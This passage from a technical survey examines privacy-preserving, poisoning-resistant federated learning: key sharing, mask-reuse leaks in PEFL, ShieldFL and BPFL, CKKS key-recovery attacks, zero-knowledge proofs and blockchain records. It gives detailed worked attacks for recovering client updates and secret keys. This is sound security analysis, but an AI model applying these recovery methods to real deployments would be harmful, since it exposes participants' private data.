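A single shared key is the easiest to set up, but *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* points out that it keeps updates private from the server only if the server colludes with nobody who has the key. In a federation of 100 clients, one client that passes the key to the server exposes the other 99. Any client that intercepts another's ciphertext can also read it, which is Wu and colleagues' objection to two schemes by Miao and colleagues.

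Chen and colleagues avoid this in AegisFL by using two key pairs. Clients encrypt their models under the second server's key, so the clients' own key cannot decrypt them. After the first server combines the models, the two servers convert the result to the clients' key. If a client leaks its key to the first server, that server can read the global model but not any individual client's model. Chen and colleagues also want to keep the final model from malicious clients, but their protocol does not achieve this. The servers send the global model to every client that passes the consistency check, and a client with a poisoned model passes as long as it encodes the same model twice.

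ShieldFL and Wu and colleagues' repaired scheme split the key between two servers so that neither can decrypt alone. They also split the same key separately between the first server and each client, so that clients can decrypt the global update. Suppose the key is 10 and the servers hold 4 and 6. For client A, the first server holds 3 and the client holds 7. If client A tells the first server its share, the server can add 3 and 7 to get the whole key. The server also has every client's ciphertext, so it can then read every update.

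Wu and colleagues claim that honest updates stay private even when one server and some clients are malicious, provided that the two servers do not collude. The abstract of their published version, from January 2026, repeats the claim. It can't hold if the first server is malicious and a malicious client gives it a key share. The server could even register its own client to get that share. A separate client key, as in AegisFL, would remove this weakness.

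PEFL, ShieldFL, AegisFL and the repaired scheme also rely on a trusted key centre, which creates the secret key and could therefore decrypt any ciphertext it obtained. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the centre with a protocol in which several parties generate the key together and none ever holds all of it, though this requires more communication and coordination.

### Giving every client a key

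In multiparty homomorphic encryption, each client holds its own secret key, and together the clients create one public key. Decryption works like the two-server version, except that every client has to contribute a share. The server can then collude with all but one of the clients and still be unable to decrypt the remaining client's update. (If those clients receive the average, they can subtract their own updates from it and find the last one anyway. Encryption can't prevent that.)

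The shares can leak information about the keys, so each client adds random "smudging" noise to its share. *Pushing Forward* puts the variance of this noise at 2<sup>*λ*</sup> times the usual amount, where *λ* is a security setting of at least 128. Making room for the noise in the ciphertexts can easily double the data that clients send, and the random numbers no longer fit in a standard machine word.

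The paper's own protocol avoids the large noise. Each client encrypts under its own key, and the protocol tracks the ciphertext noise and cancels it during decryption. But it computes only averages and assumes that everyone follows the protocol, so it can't support a check for poisoned updates. A group that wants both this much privacy and a cosine check needs the heavier version, in which every client must be online to decrypt each score.

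### Keys that reveal only a chosen result

Functional encryption instead uses functional keys, each of which reveals only the result of one calculation on a message, whereas an ordinary secret key decrypts the whole message. For example, applying a key for the vector (1, 2) to an encryption of (3, 4) gives 1 · 3 + 2 · 4 = 11, and the key holder learns nothing else about the message.

*SAMFL* (Guan, Bao and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea for poisoning detection. Each client sends a single ciphertext. One kind of key turns the ciphertexts into cosine similarities, and another turns them into the combined update. The system needs no root dataset because it gets its starting point from truth discovery, a family of methods that estimate the right answer from conflicting sources by giving more weight to those that agree best with the rest. It also adds differential privacy, with clipping on selected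 layers of the model.

This suits a cosine check well, since the server gets the number it needs without a second server decrypting masked vectors. Clients must instead trust whoever issues the keys, because a key for (1, 0, 0, …) would reveal the first entry of an update, and a full set of such keys would reveal every entry. Truth discovery, like the median, takes its reference from the clients, so it depends on most of them being honest.

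### How one server could read every update in PEFL

Liu and colleagues published PEFL in 2021 and claimed it was the first system to detect poisoned updates in encrypted form. A service provider collects the encrypted updates, and a cloud platform holds the decryption key. The provider masks values before sending them to the platform. Both are supposed to follow the protocol and never collude.

Schneider, Suresh and Yalame (2023), in *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"*, showed that the platform can recover every client's update without breaking any rule. It sees each update three times, with a different mask each time:

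- To find the median, the provider adds a random number to each entry. The number differs from entry to entry but is the same for all clients.
- To find the correlation with the median, it multiplies the whole update by one random number.
- To combine the updates, it adds one random number to every entry of the update.

The last two views are enough for the platform to recover a client's update and both masks. Suppose the update is (2, 3), the multiplier is 5 and the added number is 7. The platform sees (10, 15) and (9, 10). The entries in the second pair differ by 1, and so do the entries of the update, because adding the same number to both doesn't change their difference. The entries in the first pair differ by 5, so the multiplier is 5 / 1 = 5. Dividing (10, 15) by 5 gives the update, (2, 3), and 9 − 2 = 7 gives the added number. The method works for an update of any length, as long as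 its entries are not all equal.

The platform can also recover the updates if it knows one number in one of them. Suppose two clients send (2, 3) and (4, 1), and the platform learns that the first entry of the first update is 2. In the median step it sees the clients' first entries as 22 and 24, so the mask must be 20 and the second client's first entry must be 4. If it then sees the second client's multiplied update, (12, 3), it can tell that the multiplier is 3 and the update is (4, 1). It can work out the rest of the first update in the same way. The platform could also register as a client and so know one whole update from the start. Schneider and colleagues note that PEFL's assumptions do not forbid this.

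The multiplied view alone can reveal training data. In the earlier gradient inversion example, the server divided (0.6, 1.0) by 0.2 to recover the training example (3, 5). Multiplying all three gradients by 5 gives (3, 5) and 1, and the division still returns (3, 5). A secret multiplier therefore protects an update poorly, although it preserves the cosine. Scaling updates to length 1 does not help, for the same reason.

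Using a fresh mask for every number would hide the updates but break PEFL. If each client's value had a different random number added to it, sorting the masked values would put the clients in the wrong order, so the platform could not find the median. The correlation step also needs the whole update to be multiplied by the same number. Fixing PEFL would therefore require different protocols.

Other researchers continued to use PEFL's design after the 2023 comment. In a version of the comment posted in 2024, Schneider and colleagues reported that PEFL had 206 citations on Google Scholar. They listed three papers that acknowledged the problem and four that repeated the errors or adopted PEFL's constructions. They blamed this partly on how few people had seen their comment. A new scheme that builds on PEFL's protocols inherits the leak, whatever else it adds.

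### LSFL and ShieldFL

*LSFL* (2023), a scheme for edge computing, replaced homomorphic encryption with secret shares held by two servers. *On the Security of "LSFL"* (Wu, Zhang and Luo, 2024) reported flaws in the scheme. In their later survey of two-server schemes, Wu and colleagues trace LSFL's leak to the interaction between the servers. They note that in both LSFL and ShieldFL, the servers compare every client with the same baseline, which in LSFL is the median update. Repeating a baseline makes it easy to design a protocol whose messages an observer can combine. The same group has since reported privacy flaws in a scheme that audits data integrity, in *Vulnerabilities of NSPFL* (Wu, Luo and colleagues).

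ShieldFL's mistake is to use the same mask for two vectors. To compute the cosine similarity between a client's update and the previous global update, the first server adds the same random vector to both and sends them to the second server, which decrypts them. Suppose the client's update is (0.6, 0.8), the previous global update is (1, 0) and the mask is (5, −2). The second server sees (5.6, −1.2) and (6, −2). Subtracting the second vector from the first removes the mask and leaves (−0.4, 0.8), the difference between the client's update and the global one.

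The second server isn't supposed to know the global update, but every client receives it. If one client tells the server that the global update is (1, 0), the server can add that to the difference, (−0.4, 0.8), to get another client's update, (0.6, 0.8). The first server uses a new mask for each client, but this doesn't prevent the leak because the same mask still covers both vectors in a pair. With one client's help, the second server can read everyone's update in every round after the first.

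Even a shared mask distorts the cosine, although Wu and colleagues argue that ShieldFL needed the shared mask to get the right one. The earlier example with (1, 0), (0, 1) and a mask of (1, 1) showed this distortion, and a larger mask increases it. A shared mask of (100, 100) would change that example's cosine from its true value of 0 to 0.99995, because both vectors would then be almost entirely mask.

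The first server therefore has to correct the result anyway, and it can remove two independent masks exactly. ShieldFL's inner product expands into terms that the first server can subtract one by one, whereas PEFL's median needs the order of the values, which independent masks destroy. Wu and colleagues' repair, which masks the products instead of the vectors, also stops the leak.

### What the scores reveal

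Even when the masks work, somebody sees the scores. If the reference is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a client's score is 0.5, anyone who knows both learns that 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.5, where *x* and *y* are the first two entries of the client's update. Each score gives one such linear equation. The squared length gives a further equation, and designs that compute means add another.

Chen and colleagues argue that AegisFL is secure because there are too few equations for anyone to work out a particular entry. They count at most five equations for each client, against more than 8,192 unknowns. From this and two standard facts about encryption, they derive a theorem that the servers and malicious clients learn nothing about honest clients' sensitive information.

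Chen and colleagues are right that five equations can't determine a whole model with thousands of parameters, but an attacker may not need the whole model. Suppose a server knows that a client's update is either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), depending on whether a certain patient is in its data. With the reference (0.8, 0.6, 0), the score is 0.8 for the first update and 0.6 for the second. The server can therefore tell whether the patient is in the data from one equation in three unknowns, and could do the same with a million unknowns. Real updates are never this predictable, so a real attacker would get only a probability. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and traffic, but not how much an attacker can infer from the scores. Their count of equations makes full reconstruction implausible, but this is a much weaker result than the theorem they state.

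Wu and colleagues are more careful in their proof, which compares the real protocol with an ideal one in which the servers also receive the lengths and cosines. The proof is therefore meant to show that the messages reveal nothing beyond those scores. It doesn't address whether the scores themselves are harmless.

The risk grows when someone can choose the reference. A reference of (0, 0, 1, 0, …) makes the score equal to the third entry of the update. A single entry can reveal private information. For example, in a model with one input for each dictionary word, a non-zero entry can show that the user typed a particular word.

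In Wu and colleagues' scheme, a malicious first server could do this by multiplying a client's encrypted update by such a vector instead of the real reference, adding the usual masks and asking the second server for the total. The second server would see only random-looking numbers, so it couldn't detect the change. The first server could even read several entries at once. If the update began with (0.612, 0.791), the reference (1, 1000, 0, …) would return 791.612. The claim of privacy against one malicious server therefore fails in this way too.

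Clients can sometimes choose the reference too. Under ShieldFL's rule, which the repaired scheme keeps, the servers compare every update with the one that looks most poisoned. A malicious client can send an update with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, which passes the length check because its length is 1. In a large model, its cosine with the previous global update is likely to be close to zero, and if the honest clients all score higher, the servers use it as the reference. Each honest client's next score is then its own entry in that position. The first server sees those scores while following the protocol, and the malicious client only has to tell it which position it chose. Rules that compare all pairs of clients, such as FLAME's, give every client this opportunity.

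These probes are impossible if no participant can choose the reference. Capping the number of scores per update limits the damage, and so does rounding each score to two or three digits, since a weighting rule hardly needs more.

### How a decrypted number can expose a CKKS key

Scores can also reveal the secret key, because the noise in a CKKS ciphertext stays in the result after decryption. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) showed that anyone who has both a ciphertext and its decrypted result can use this noise to find the key.

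Decrypting a CKKS ciphertext (*c*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>) gives

*c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> · *s* = *m* + *e*

where *s* is the secret key, *m* the message and *e* the noise. In a toy version with ordinary whole numbers that wrap around at 17, let *s* = 3, *m* = 10 and *e* = 1. If *c*<sub>1</sub> = 5, then *c*<sub>0</sub> = 13, because 13 + 15 = 28, which wraps around to 11. An observer who knows (13, 5) and the result 11 subtracts 13 from 11 and gets −2, or 15 after wrapping. So 5*s* = 15, and *s* = 3.

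An exact scheme would remove the noise and return 10. The observer's calculation would then give 5*s* = 14, and the wrong key, 13. In the toy version, the observer could try a few values for the noise, but a real ciphertext has thousands of noise values, one for each coefficient of a polynomial, which is too many to guess. CKKS leaves them all in the decrypted result, so the observer doesn't have to guess.

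The attack requires no tampering. Li and Micciancio tested it on the main open-source libraries, including Microsoft's SEAL, IBM's HElib, HEAAN and PALISADE, using common calculations such as the variance of a dataset. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, and the attack recovered the key every time in almost every setting. The few failures occurred in extreme settings where rounding had made the result less precise, and the researchers consider those settings insecure too. The attack does not contradict the original security proof for CKKS, which covers attackers who see ciphertexts but not decrypted results.

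*Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* argues that the attack doesn't apply to some federated systems because the server never receives anything decrypted. That is reasonable for plain averaging, as long as no client passes the decrypted model back to the server, but it no longer holds once the server receives scores.

In AegisFL, the first server could use the results of the check to recover the second server's key. The first server computes an encrypted inner product and sends the second server the data needed to decrypt a single coefficient. The second server returns the result, which the published algorithm divides by a fixed scale but does not round or cover with noise. The first server still has the ciphertext, so each result gives it one exact linear equation in the key's 8,192 coefficients. With 30 clients, it receives a length,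 an inner product and a mean for each client, plus two numbers for the global model, which makes 92 equations per round. After about 90 rounds, it would have enough equations to solve for the key by ordinary linear algebra and could then decrypt every model the clients had sent.

This is a hand calculation from the published algorithms, and nobody appears to have run the attack. The calculation assumes that the equations are independent and that the software returns the numbers at full precision. But the attack needs only a semi-honest first server, which AegisFL is supposed to withstand. Chen and colleagues counted the equations about each client's model but overlooked those about the key, which stays the same from round to round.

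Rounding would be a remedy that needs little computation. AegisFL scales numbers up by 2<sup>40</sup>, so rounding each score to three decimals would remove about the last 30 binary digits, which should include those affected by encryption noise. Li and Micciancio consider rounding promising but warn that it needs careful analysis.

### How much noise is enough

The more common remedy, called noise flooding, is to add fresh random noise to each result before anyone sees it. Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell proved in 2022 that CKKS is secure if the added Gaussian noise is large enough, according to Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024). The right amount is hard to determine because the added noise has to hide the noise already in the ciphertext, which depends on the calculation and its inputs.

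*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on OpenFHE, a library that had adopted this remedy. OpenFHE estimated the existing noise for an average case, and the attack recovered the key from a single shared result. An average-case estimate can be too low. For example, if a server adds 100 ciphertexts with independent errors of size 1, the total error is about 10, but if all 100 are copies of the same ciphertext, it is 100. An attacker who can choose the inputs can cause the larger error, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the added noise must be sized for the worst case.

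That advice fits federated learning well. The servers run the same calculation in every round, which makes the noise easier to bound, but a Byzantine client can send any input. A noise estimate based on honest updates would be the same kind of average-case estimate that failed.

A server that can get the same ciphertext decrypted many times, with fresh noise each time, can also average the noise away. Deriving the noise from the ciphertext, so that a repeated request gets the same answer, was meant to prevent this, but Guo and colleagues found a way around that too. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning models under a jointly held CKKS key, decrypts only one number in its selection step. Each holder of a key share still adds smudging noise, and the paper analyses repeated queries as a separate attack. In Wu and colleagues' repaired scheme, each server adds noise to its part of every decryption,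 which blocks the simple calculation that works against AegisFL. But this noise is only as large as the noise used in ordinary encryption, and their security proof does not address Li and Micciancio's attack.

OpenFHE's default CKKS mode does not flood results with noise, so *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), which uses that mode, claims no security against an observer of decrypted results. The library's protected mode, which is still experimental, uses a trial run to estimate the noise and then a fresh key pair for the real calculation. The paper advises anyone who releases results to a party that also sees the ciphertexts to follow OpenFHE's guidance for their exact calculation and number of queries. With 30 clients and three scores per client in each round, 1,000 rounds require 90,000 decryptions. Changing the key regularly would limit the number of decryptions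 under each key.

Hiding the score and revealing only whether it passed is not fully secure either. Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) recovered complete keys from yes-or-no reactions in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*. In their attack, a malicious server sends a client specially built ciphertexts and watches whether the client accepts the decrypted result or asks for a new one. Each ciphertext decrypts to a number in the acceptable range only if the server has guessed one coefficient of the key correctly.

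Each coefficient of the key can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the server needs fewer than two questions per coefficient on average. Recovering a key with 4,096 coefficients took about 6,800 questions and 30 seconds. A key with 65,536 coefficients took about 109,000 questions and, at one standard setting, less than two and a half hours. When only 32 of 4,096 coefficients were non-zero, about 340 questions were enough. The client can't easily spot the attack, because fresh randomness makes every ciphertext look new.

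The attack does not carry over directly to the length and consistency checks in these designs, because it requires a server that deviates from the protocol and uses public keys for rotating ciphertexts, which AegisFL does not need. But those checks also return a yes or no about a decrypted value to a server that built the ciphertext. A designer who wants to allow for a malicious server has to show that the server cannot combine these answers to recover a key.

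### Who should see the final model

Somebody also has to decrypt the trained model. According to Chen and colleagues, PEFL and ShieldFL reveal it only to the clients, while FheFL and the schemes by Lu and colleagues and by Miao and colleagues also reveal it to the server. *Pushing Forward* traces the practice of revealing results to the server back to wireless sensor networks, where the party that collected the readings also wanted the total. In a federation of hospitals, however, the clients want the model and the server only coordinates. Every intermediate model the server can read is another source of leakage.

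Hiding the model from the server conflicts with FLTrust, whose server has to read it. A secret shared with every client is also easy to leak. ShieldFL's privacy depended on the second server not having the global update, but any client could have sent it to that server.

### Checks to make on any protocol

- **Mask reuse.** Write down everything each party decrypts, including values from different steps of the protocol, and look for two values that share a mask. Subtract them if the mask was added, or divide them if it was multiplied.
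- **Known plaintexts.** Assume that each server controls one client. Give it that client's update, its key share and the global update, then see what else it can work out.
- **Scores.** Find out who sees them, at what precision and how often, and who can influence the reference. Under CKKS, check whether anyone who sees a score also has the ciphertext it came from.
- **The final model.** List everyone who can read the global model in each round, and check that no other part of the protocol relies on their not knowing it.

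## Checking that clients and servers follow the protocol

A cosine check protects the model only if the servers test the same vector that they later add to the average, and only if that vector has the promised length and format. A client that can submit one vector for testing and another for aggregation gets full weight for any poison it likes. A dishonest server can do even more damage, because it can ignore the scores altogether. The main remedies each stop a different kind of cheating:

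| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random-vector check | A client encoding two different vectors | A client encoding the same poison twice |
| Client's proof of length | Oversized updates | Harmful directions at a permitted length |
| Client's proof of cosine and distance | Vectors far from the reference | Poison close to the reference |
| Server's proof of filtering | A server changing scores, selections or totals | A server reading the updates |
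| Homomorphic authenticators | A server changing the sum | Poisoned updates and dishonest weights |
| Trusted hardware | An operator reading or changing the calculation | Flaws in the hardware, and poison that the rule misses |

### Testing one vector and aggregating another

AegisFL encodes each update in two ways, forward and backward, which creates an opportunity to break the protocol. The servers compute the update's inner product with the reference from the backward encoding and its squared length from both encodings, but the global model that clients receive is the weighted average of the forward encodings.

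Suppose the reference is (1, 0), and a client encodes (1, 50) forwards and (1, 0) backwards. The inner product with the reference is 1. The supposed squared length is (1, 50) · (1, 0), which is also 1. The servers therefore compute a cosine of 1, and (1, 50) enters the average at full weight.

AegisFL checks whether a client's two encoded vectors match by comparing their inner products with a random vector that the client can't predict. If *d* is the difference between the encoded vectors and *r* is the random vector, a cheating client passes only when *r* · *d* is almost zero.

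The strength of the check depends on the range of the random numbers, which Chen and colleagues do not specify. If each entry of *r* were 0 or 1, a client that changed a single entry would pass half the time. If each entry were a random whole number from −500 to 500, any sizeable change would have at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of passing. AegisFL also skips the check in the first round, when it assumes that every client is honest.

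Wu and colleagues' scheme needs no such check, because the servers test and aggregate the same ciphertext. But the format can still cause problems, because a CKKS slot holds a complex number. One of the two repairs for the scheme's encoding mistake puts a single real number in each slot. By my hand calculation, a client could defeat that repair by sending (10, 9.95*i*). Squaring the slots gives 100 and about −99, which add up to about 1, so the update passes the length check. Clients that read only the real parts then receive an update ten times too long. The other repair flips the sign of the imaginary part in one copy before multiplying, so the sum is about 100 + 99 = 199 and the update fails the check.

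### Proving a length without showing the update

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the server that a hidden vector satisfies some condition, without revealing anything else about the vector. The client first publishes a commitment, which hides a value but prevents the client from changing it later. A common kind, the Pedersen commitment, has the form

*c* = *m* · *G* + *o* · *H*

where *m* is the value, *o* is a random number, and *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values.

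To prove that a committed number lies between 0 and 7, the client can commit to the number's three binary digits. It proves that each digit *b* satisfies *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, so that *b* is 0 or 1, and that the digits make up the number. To prove that its update meets a length limit, the client does the same for the limit minus the squared length, which shows that the difference is not negative.

*RoFL* (2021) used Bulletproofs, a proof system, to add such range proofs to secure aggregation. The proof's size grows with the logarithm of the number of ranges, so doubling the number of parameters adds only a small, fixed amount.

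These proofs use whole numbers that wrap around at a large modulus, so a vector of the wrong length can pass as a unit vector. If numbers wrapped around at 17, for example, the vector (3, 3) would pass because its squared length, 18, would become 1. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, prevent this by keeping every intermediate number below half the modulus. With about 1,000 clients, a million parameters and a 256-bit modulus, this limit leaves 24 binary digits after the point, which is ample for training.

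The proof also has to cover the vector that the server adds up. In ACORN-detect, an earlier protocol described in *Armadillo* (2025), each client proves that its vector has a valid length and that it added its mask to that same vector. The clients and server then check that the masks the server removes match the clients' commitments. The server can detect cheating, but the protocol does not guarantee that the round will produce a result.

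A valid length proof does not show direction, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same length. In RoFL's experiments, length limits stopped attacks in which a single client replaces the whole model, but did little against attacks that exploit the model's ability to memorise unusual examples. *ByzSFL* (2025) argues that length checks do not achieve true Byzantine robustness, which often requires cosine similarity or robust averaging.

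*EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any integrity check and remove updates that fail it, without revealing the others. With 100 clients, 10 per cent of them poisoning, it trained a digit-recognition model to the same accuracy as training without poison, and each round took 2.4 seconds. How well it protects against poisoning depends on the check the designer chooses.

### Proving similarity in BPFL

BPFL, which Nie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, proposed, requires each client to prove that its model is close to a reference in both direction and distance. It works as follows:

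1. During setup, each client encrypts a random seed with Paillier, and the server adds the ciphertexts. The clients decrypt the total and use it to generate one mask, *r*, which they all share.
2. The server trains a reference model on 200 clean examples and publishes it with two thresholds.
3. Each client trains its model and uploads the model plus *r*.
4. The client proves that its model's cosine with the reference is high enough, that its distance from the reference is small enough, and that the upload equals the model plus the mask.
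5. The server averages the uploads with valid proofs, and the clients subtract *r* from the result.

Without a further check, a client could claim a false mask that makes any upload look valid. Suppose the reference is (1, 0), the real mask is (5, 7) and the attacker wants to submit (−10, −10). It uploads (−10, −10) + (5, 7) = (−5, −3). In the proof, it claims its model is (1, 0) and its mask is (−6, −3), which add up to the upload. The server would accept the proof, and the clients would later subtract the real mask and receive the poisoned update.

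Nie and colleagues prevent this with a hash, a short fingerprint of the mask *r*. Every client sends its hash to the server, which keeps the most common one. Each proof must then use a mask with that hash. This works as long as more than half the clients are honest.

The proof system, Groth16, produces proofs of three group elements regardless of the model's size. For LeNet-5, a small image model, setup took 64.56 seconds, and each proof took 28.2 seconds to create and 0.24 seconds to verify. Over the 300 rounds in the experiments, each client would spend about 2 hours 20 minutes creating proofs. The setup also requires a trusted third party, because anyone who keeps the secret random numbers used in the setup can forge proofs.

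### Three weaknesses in BPFL

To avoid square roots and division, BPFL squares the cosine condition. The proof then shows that

(*w* · *w<sub>S</sub>*)² ≥ *τ*² · ‖*w*‖² · ‖*w<sub>S</sub>*‖²

where *w* is the client's model, *w<sub>S</sub>* is the reference and *τ* is the cosine threshold, which was 0.99 in the experiments. Squaring removes the sign, so with the reference (1, 0), the opposite vector (−1, 0) satisfies the condition too. The distance limit rejects all such reversed models if the reference is longer than the limit, but a looser limit would let some through. Lesaignoux and colleagues use the same squaring method and add the missing condition that the inner product is not negative.

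BPFL also compares whole models, which can hide the direction of a single round's update. Suppose the global model is (10, 0), an honest update is (0, 0.4) and a poisoned one is (0, −0.4). The resulting models are (10, 0.4) and (10, −0.4). If the honest model is the reference, the poisoned model has a cosine similarity of 0.997 to it and a distance of 0.8 from it. The poisoned model would pass both the cosine threshold and the distance limit of 0.93 that Nie and colleagues used on three of their four datasets, even though the updates point in opposite directions.

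A more serious problem is that the server can recover a client's exact update, because the clients share a mask and keep it from round to round. Subtracting the masked global model from a client's next upload cancels the mask. For example, if the global model is (2, 3) and the mask is (5, 7), the server holds (7, 10). A client that trains the model to (2.1, 2.8) uploads (7.1, 9.8), and subtracting gives (0.1, −0.2), the client's exact update. The server can also subtract one client's upload from another's, which Nie and colleagues acknowledge but consider harmless.

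From the second round on, a semi-honest server can therefore read every update and try gradient inversion, despite the paper's privacy theorem. The paper's inversion tests attacked the masked models directly, so they do not cover this subtraction. A fresh mask in each round would prevent it, although the server could still see the differences between clients.

### Proofs built on lattices

Many of these proofs rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. *LZKSA* (Lu and Lu, 2025) proposes lattice-based proofs designed to withstand such a computer. However, *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) reports that LZKSA is neither sound nor zero-knowledge, so a dishonest client may be able to prove something false, and an honest client's proof may reveal private information.

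*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) builds a larger system on LZKSA. Clients prove that they used the correct masking key and that their committed gradients satisfy limits on length and cosine similarity. These are the right conditions for a cosine-based defence, but a system that keeps LZKSA's proofs without repairing them has the same flaws.

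TAPAS has its own lattice-based proofs and a version based on Bulletproofs. Both can show that a client masked its update correctly and kept its length within a limit, but TAPAS does not check the update's direction.

### What a dishonest server can do

These client checks lose their value if the server can replace the result. In a scheme with a public encryption key, a malicious first server can encrypt a vector of its choice and present it as the global update. It can also give one client all the weight. In AegisFL, a malicious second server could return false scores or remove honest clients from the list of those that passed the consistency check.

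Most two-server schemes assume that both servers follow the protocol. Wu and colleagues do not guarantee a correct result if one server is malicious. They suggest adding zero-knowledge proofs or audits based on authentication codes, but leave this to future work.

Keeping updates private from a malicious server is easier than guaranteeing a correct output. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou compare Prio and Elsa, two earlier systems that each use two servers. Prio assumes semi-honest servers. Elsa keeps honest clients' data private from a malicious server but does not guarantee that the output is correct. When a check fails in Elsa, the honest server also can't determine whether a client sent bad data or the other server misreported it.

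The strongest versions of TAPAS identify the cheater. Each client sends its encrypted update to one server and a short secret seed to the other. The second server adds up the seeds, and the first uses the total to decrypt only the sum of the updates. Before aggregation, the parties sign what they have sent, so the honest server can prove who deviated. The round still stops when someone deviates, but a malicious server can no longer blame an honest client. For vectors with 262,144 entries, the paper reports that TAPAS was 93 times faster than Prio and 17.5 times faster than Elsa.

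### Making the server prove its filtering

Lesaignoux and colleagues go further and require the server to prove that it applied a cosine filter correctly. Each client scales its update to length 1, publishes a commitment to every entry, and publishes another commitment to the original length. The server then:

1. adds up the scaled updates to get the reference direction;
2. proves that it computed each client's inner product with the reference correctly;
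3. proves that it accepted exactly the clients whose cosine reached the threshold;
4. proves that it averaged the accepted updates correctly.

Anyone can verify the proofs, but the proofs do not reveal the updates, which clients the server rejected, or how many it rejected. The clients publish their commitments on an append-only public record, such as a blockchain, so the server cannot leave out a client without being noticed. At the sizes tested, creating and verifying the proofs took minutes, and the proofs were hundreds of megabytes in size.

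However, the server sees every update unencrypted, so this does not yet protect encrypted updates. The reference it compares them with also comes from clients, so attackers can influence it. The server also multiplies each accepted update by its original length, which the client reports. The published proofs do not cap that length, except to prevent numbers from wrapping around. A client could commit to the harmless-looking direction (0.8, 0.6), report a length of 1,000 and dominate the average. The server would correctly prove that it had used the inflated length. A range proof that caps the reported length would prevent this.

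### Homomorphic authenticators

*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check a sum with much less computation. An authenticator is a signature that only the holder of a secret key can create. A homomorphic authenticator also lets the server combine signatures on separate updates into a valid signature on their total.

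As a simplified example, suppose a client signs a number by multiplying it by a secret number, 7. The signatures on 3 and 4 are 21 and 28, which add up to 49, the correct signature on their sum, 7. A server that changed the sum to 8 would need the signature 56. Here the server could find the secret by dividing 49 by the sum. The real scheme prevents that with elliptic curves and gives every client its own key.

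A trusted party creates the public parameters and can then go offline. In each round, each client masks its update with pairwise masks and signs the unmasked version. The server adds up the masked updates, combines the signatures, and returns both results. Each client then checks the combined signature against the participants' published keys.

Signing an update with one million parameters took 2.8 seconds, and verifying the total took about 10 milliseconds. Combining the signatures of 1,000 clients took about 15 milliseconds. In the experiments, each update was split into ten columns with a 0.28-kilobyte signature for each, so the signatures added only 2.8 kilobytes per update.

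The method detects a server that changes the total or adds an update of its own. It does not detect poisoned updates, because a malicious client can sign them too. It also covers only an unweighted sum, whereas in a cosine-based defence the server multiplies each update by a weight. Clients would need separate proof that the weights came from the correct scores.

A client can also sign one vector and upload another. If a malicious client signs (3, 4) but masks and uploads (4, 3), the combined signature will not match the total, so the honest clients will reject the round and suspect the server. One client can therefore repeatedly halt training unless it has to prove that its signature and its masked upload contain the same vector.

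### Running the aggregation in trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, called an enclave, that hides data from the machine's operator. Code inside the enclave can decrypt the updates and apply any aggregation rule to the unencrypted numbers, which avoids the difficulty of comparing and sorting ciphertexts.

*Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (Akram, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Secret Network, a public blockchain whose nodes run programs inside Intel SGX enclaves. Clients send encrypted updates to a program that stores them until it has enough, then decrypts them inside the enclave and applies Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. At least two-thirds of the validators, the nodes that approve new blocks, have to agree on the result.

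With 15 clients and 79,510 parameters, the trimmed mean took 2.96 seconds. Choffrut and colleagues' fully encrypted version took more than a minute even on 16 cores. Each client also needed about 4 seconds to submit its update.

This design replaces trust in two separate servers with trust in Intel's hardware and the network's validators. Because each validator decrypts the updates in its own enclave, someone who broke into one enclave could read them, even if the other validators kept the result correct. The program's owner can also add or remove clients and shut the program down at any time. Anyone on the network can read the latest global model, which would be unacceptable for a group of hospitals that wants to keep its model private.

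Enclaves could in principle run a cosine check easily, but the Secret Network charges for computation and storage, and Akram and colleagues judged cosine distance too expensive to use there. Storage fees rise with each update, so storing the fifteenth costs 15 times as much as storing the first, and storing all 15 costs 120 times as much. If a fee gets too high, the network rejects the update, and the program may never collect enough updates to start aggregating them.

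## Recording the process on a blockchain

Signatures, commitments and proofs expose cheating only if everyone checks the same ones. A server that shows each client a different set can still favour any client. A blockchain gives all participants one shared record to check.

*Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning* (Cai, Chen et al., 2025) describes a blockchain as a ledger that many computers (nodes) hold in identical copies. Each block contains some data and a hash of the block before it. If somebody alters block 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in block 6. They could recompute block 6 and every block after it, but the other nodes would still have the original blocks.

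The nodes also need a consensus mechanism, a way to agree on the next block. In Bitcoin's proof of work, nodes race to solve a puzzle and the winner adds the block. Organisations that know one another can vote instead. In practical Byzantine fault tolerance, one node proposes a block and more than two-thirds of the nodes must approve it in each of several phases. With four nodes, three must agree, so one dishonest node can't get a block approved alone.

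Anyone can join a public chain. *A Survey on Blockchain-Based Federated Learning and Data Privacy* (Chhetri, Gopali and colleagues, 2023) defines a consortium chain as one in which only selected nodes may create blocks. Many chains can run smart contracts, programs that the nodes execute automatically.

### PBFL

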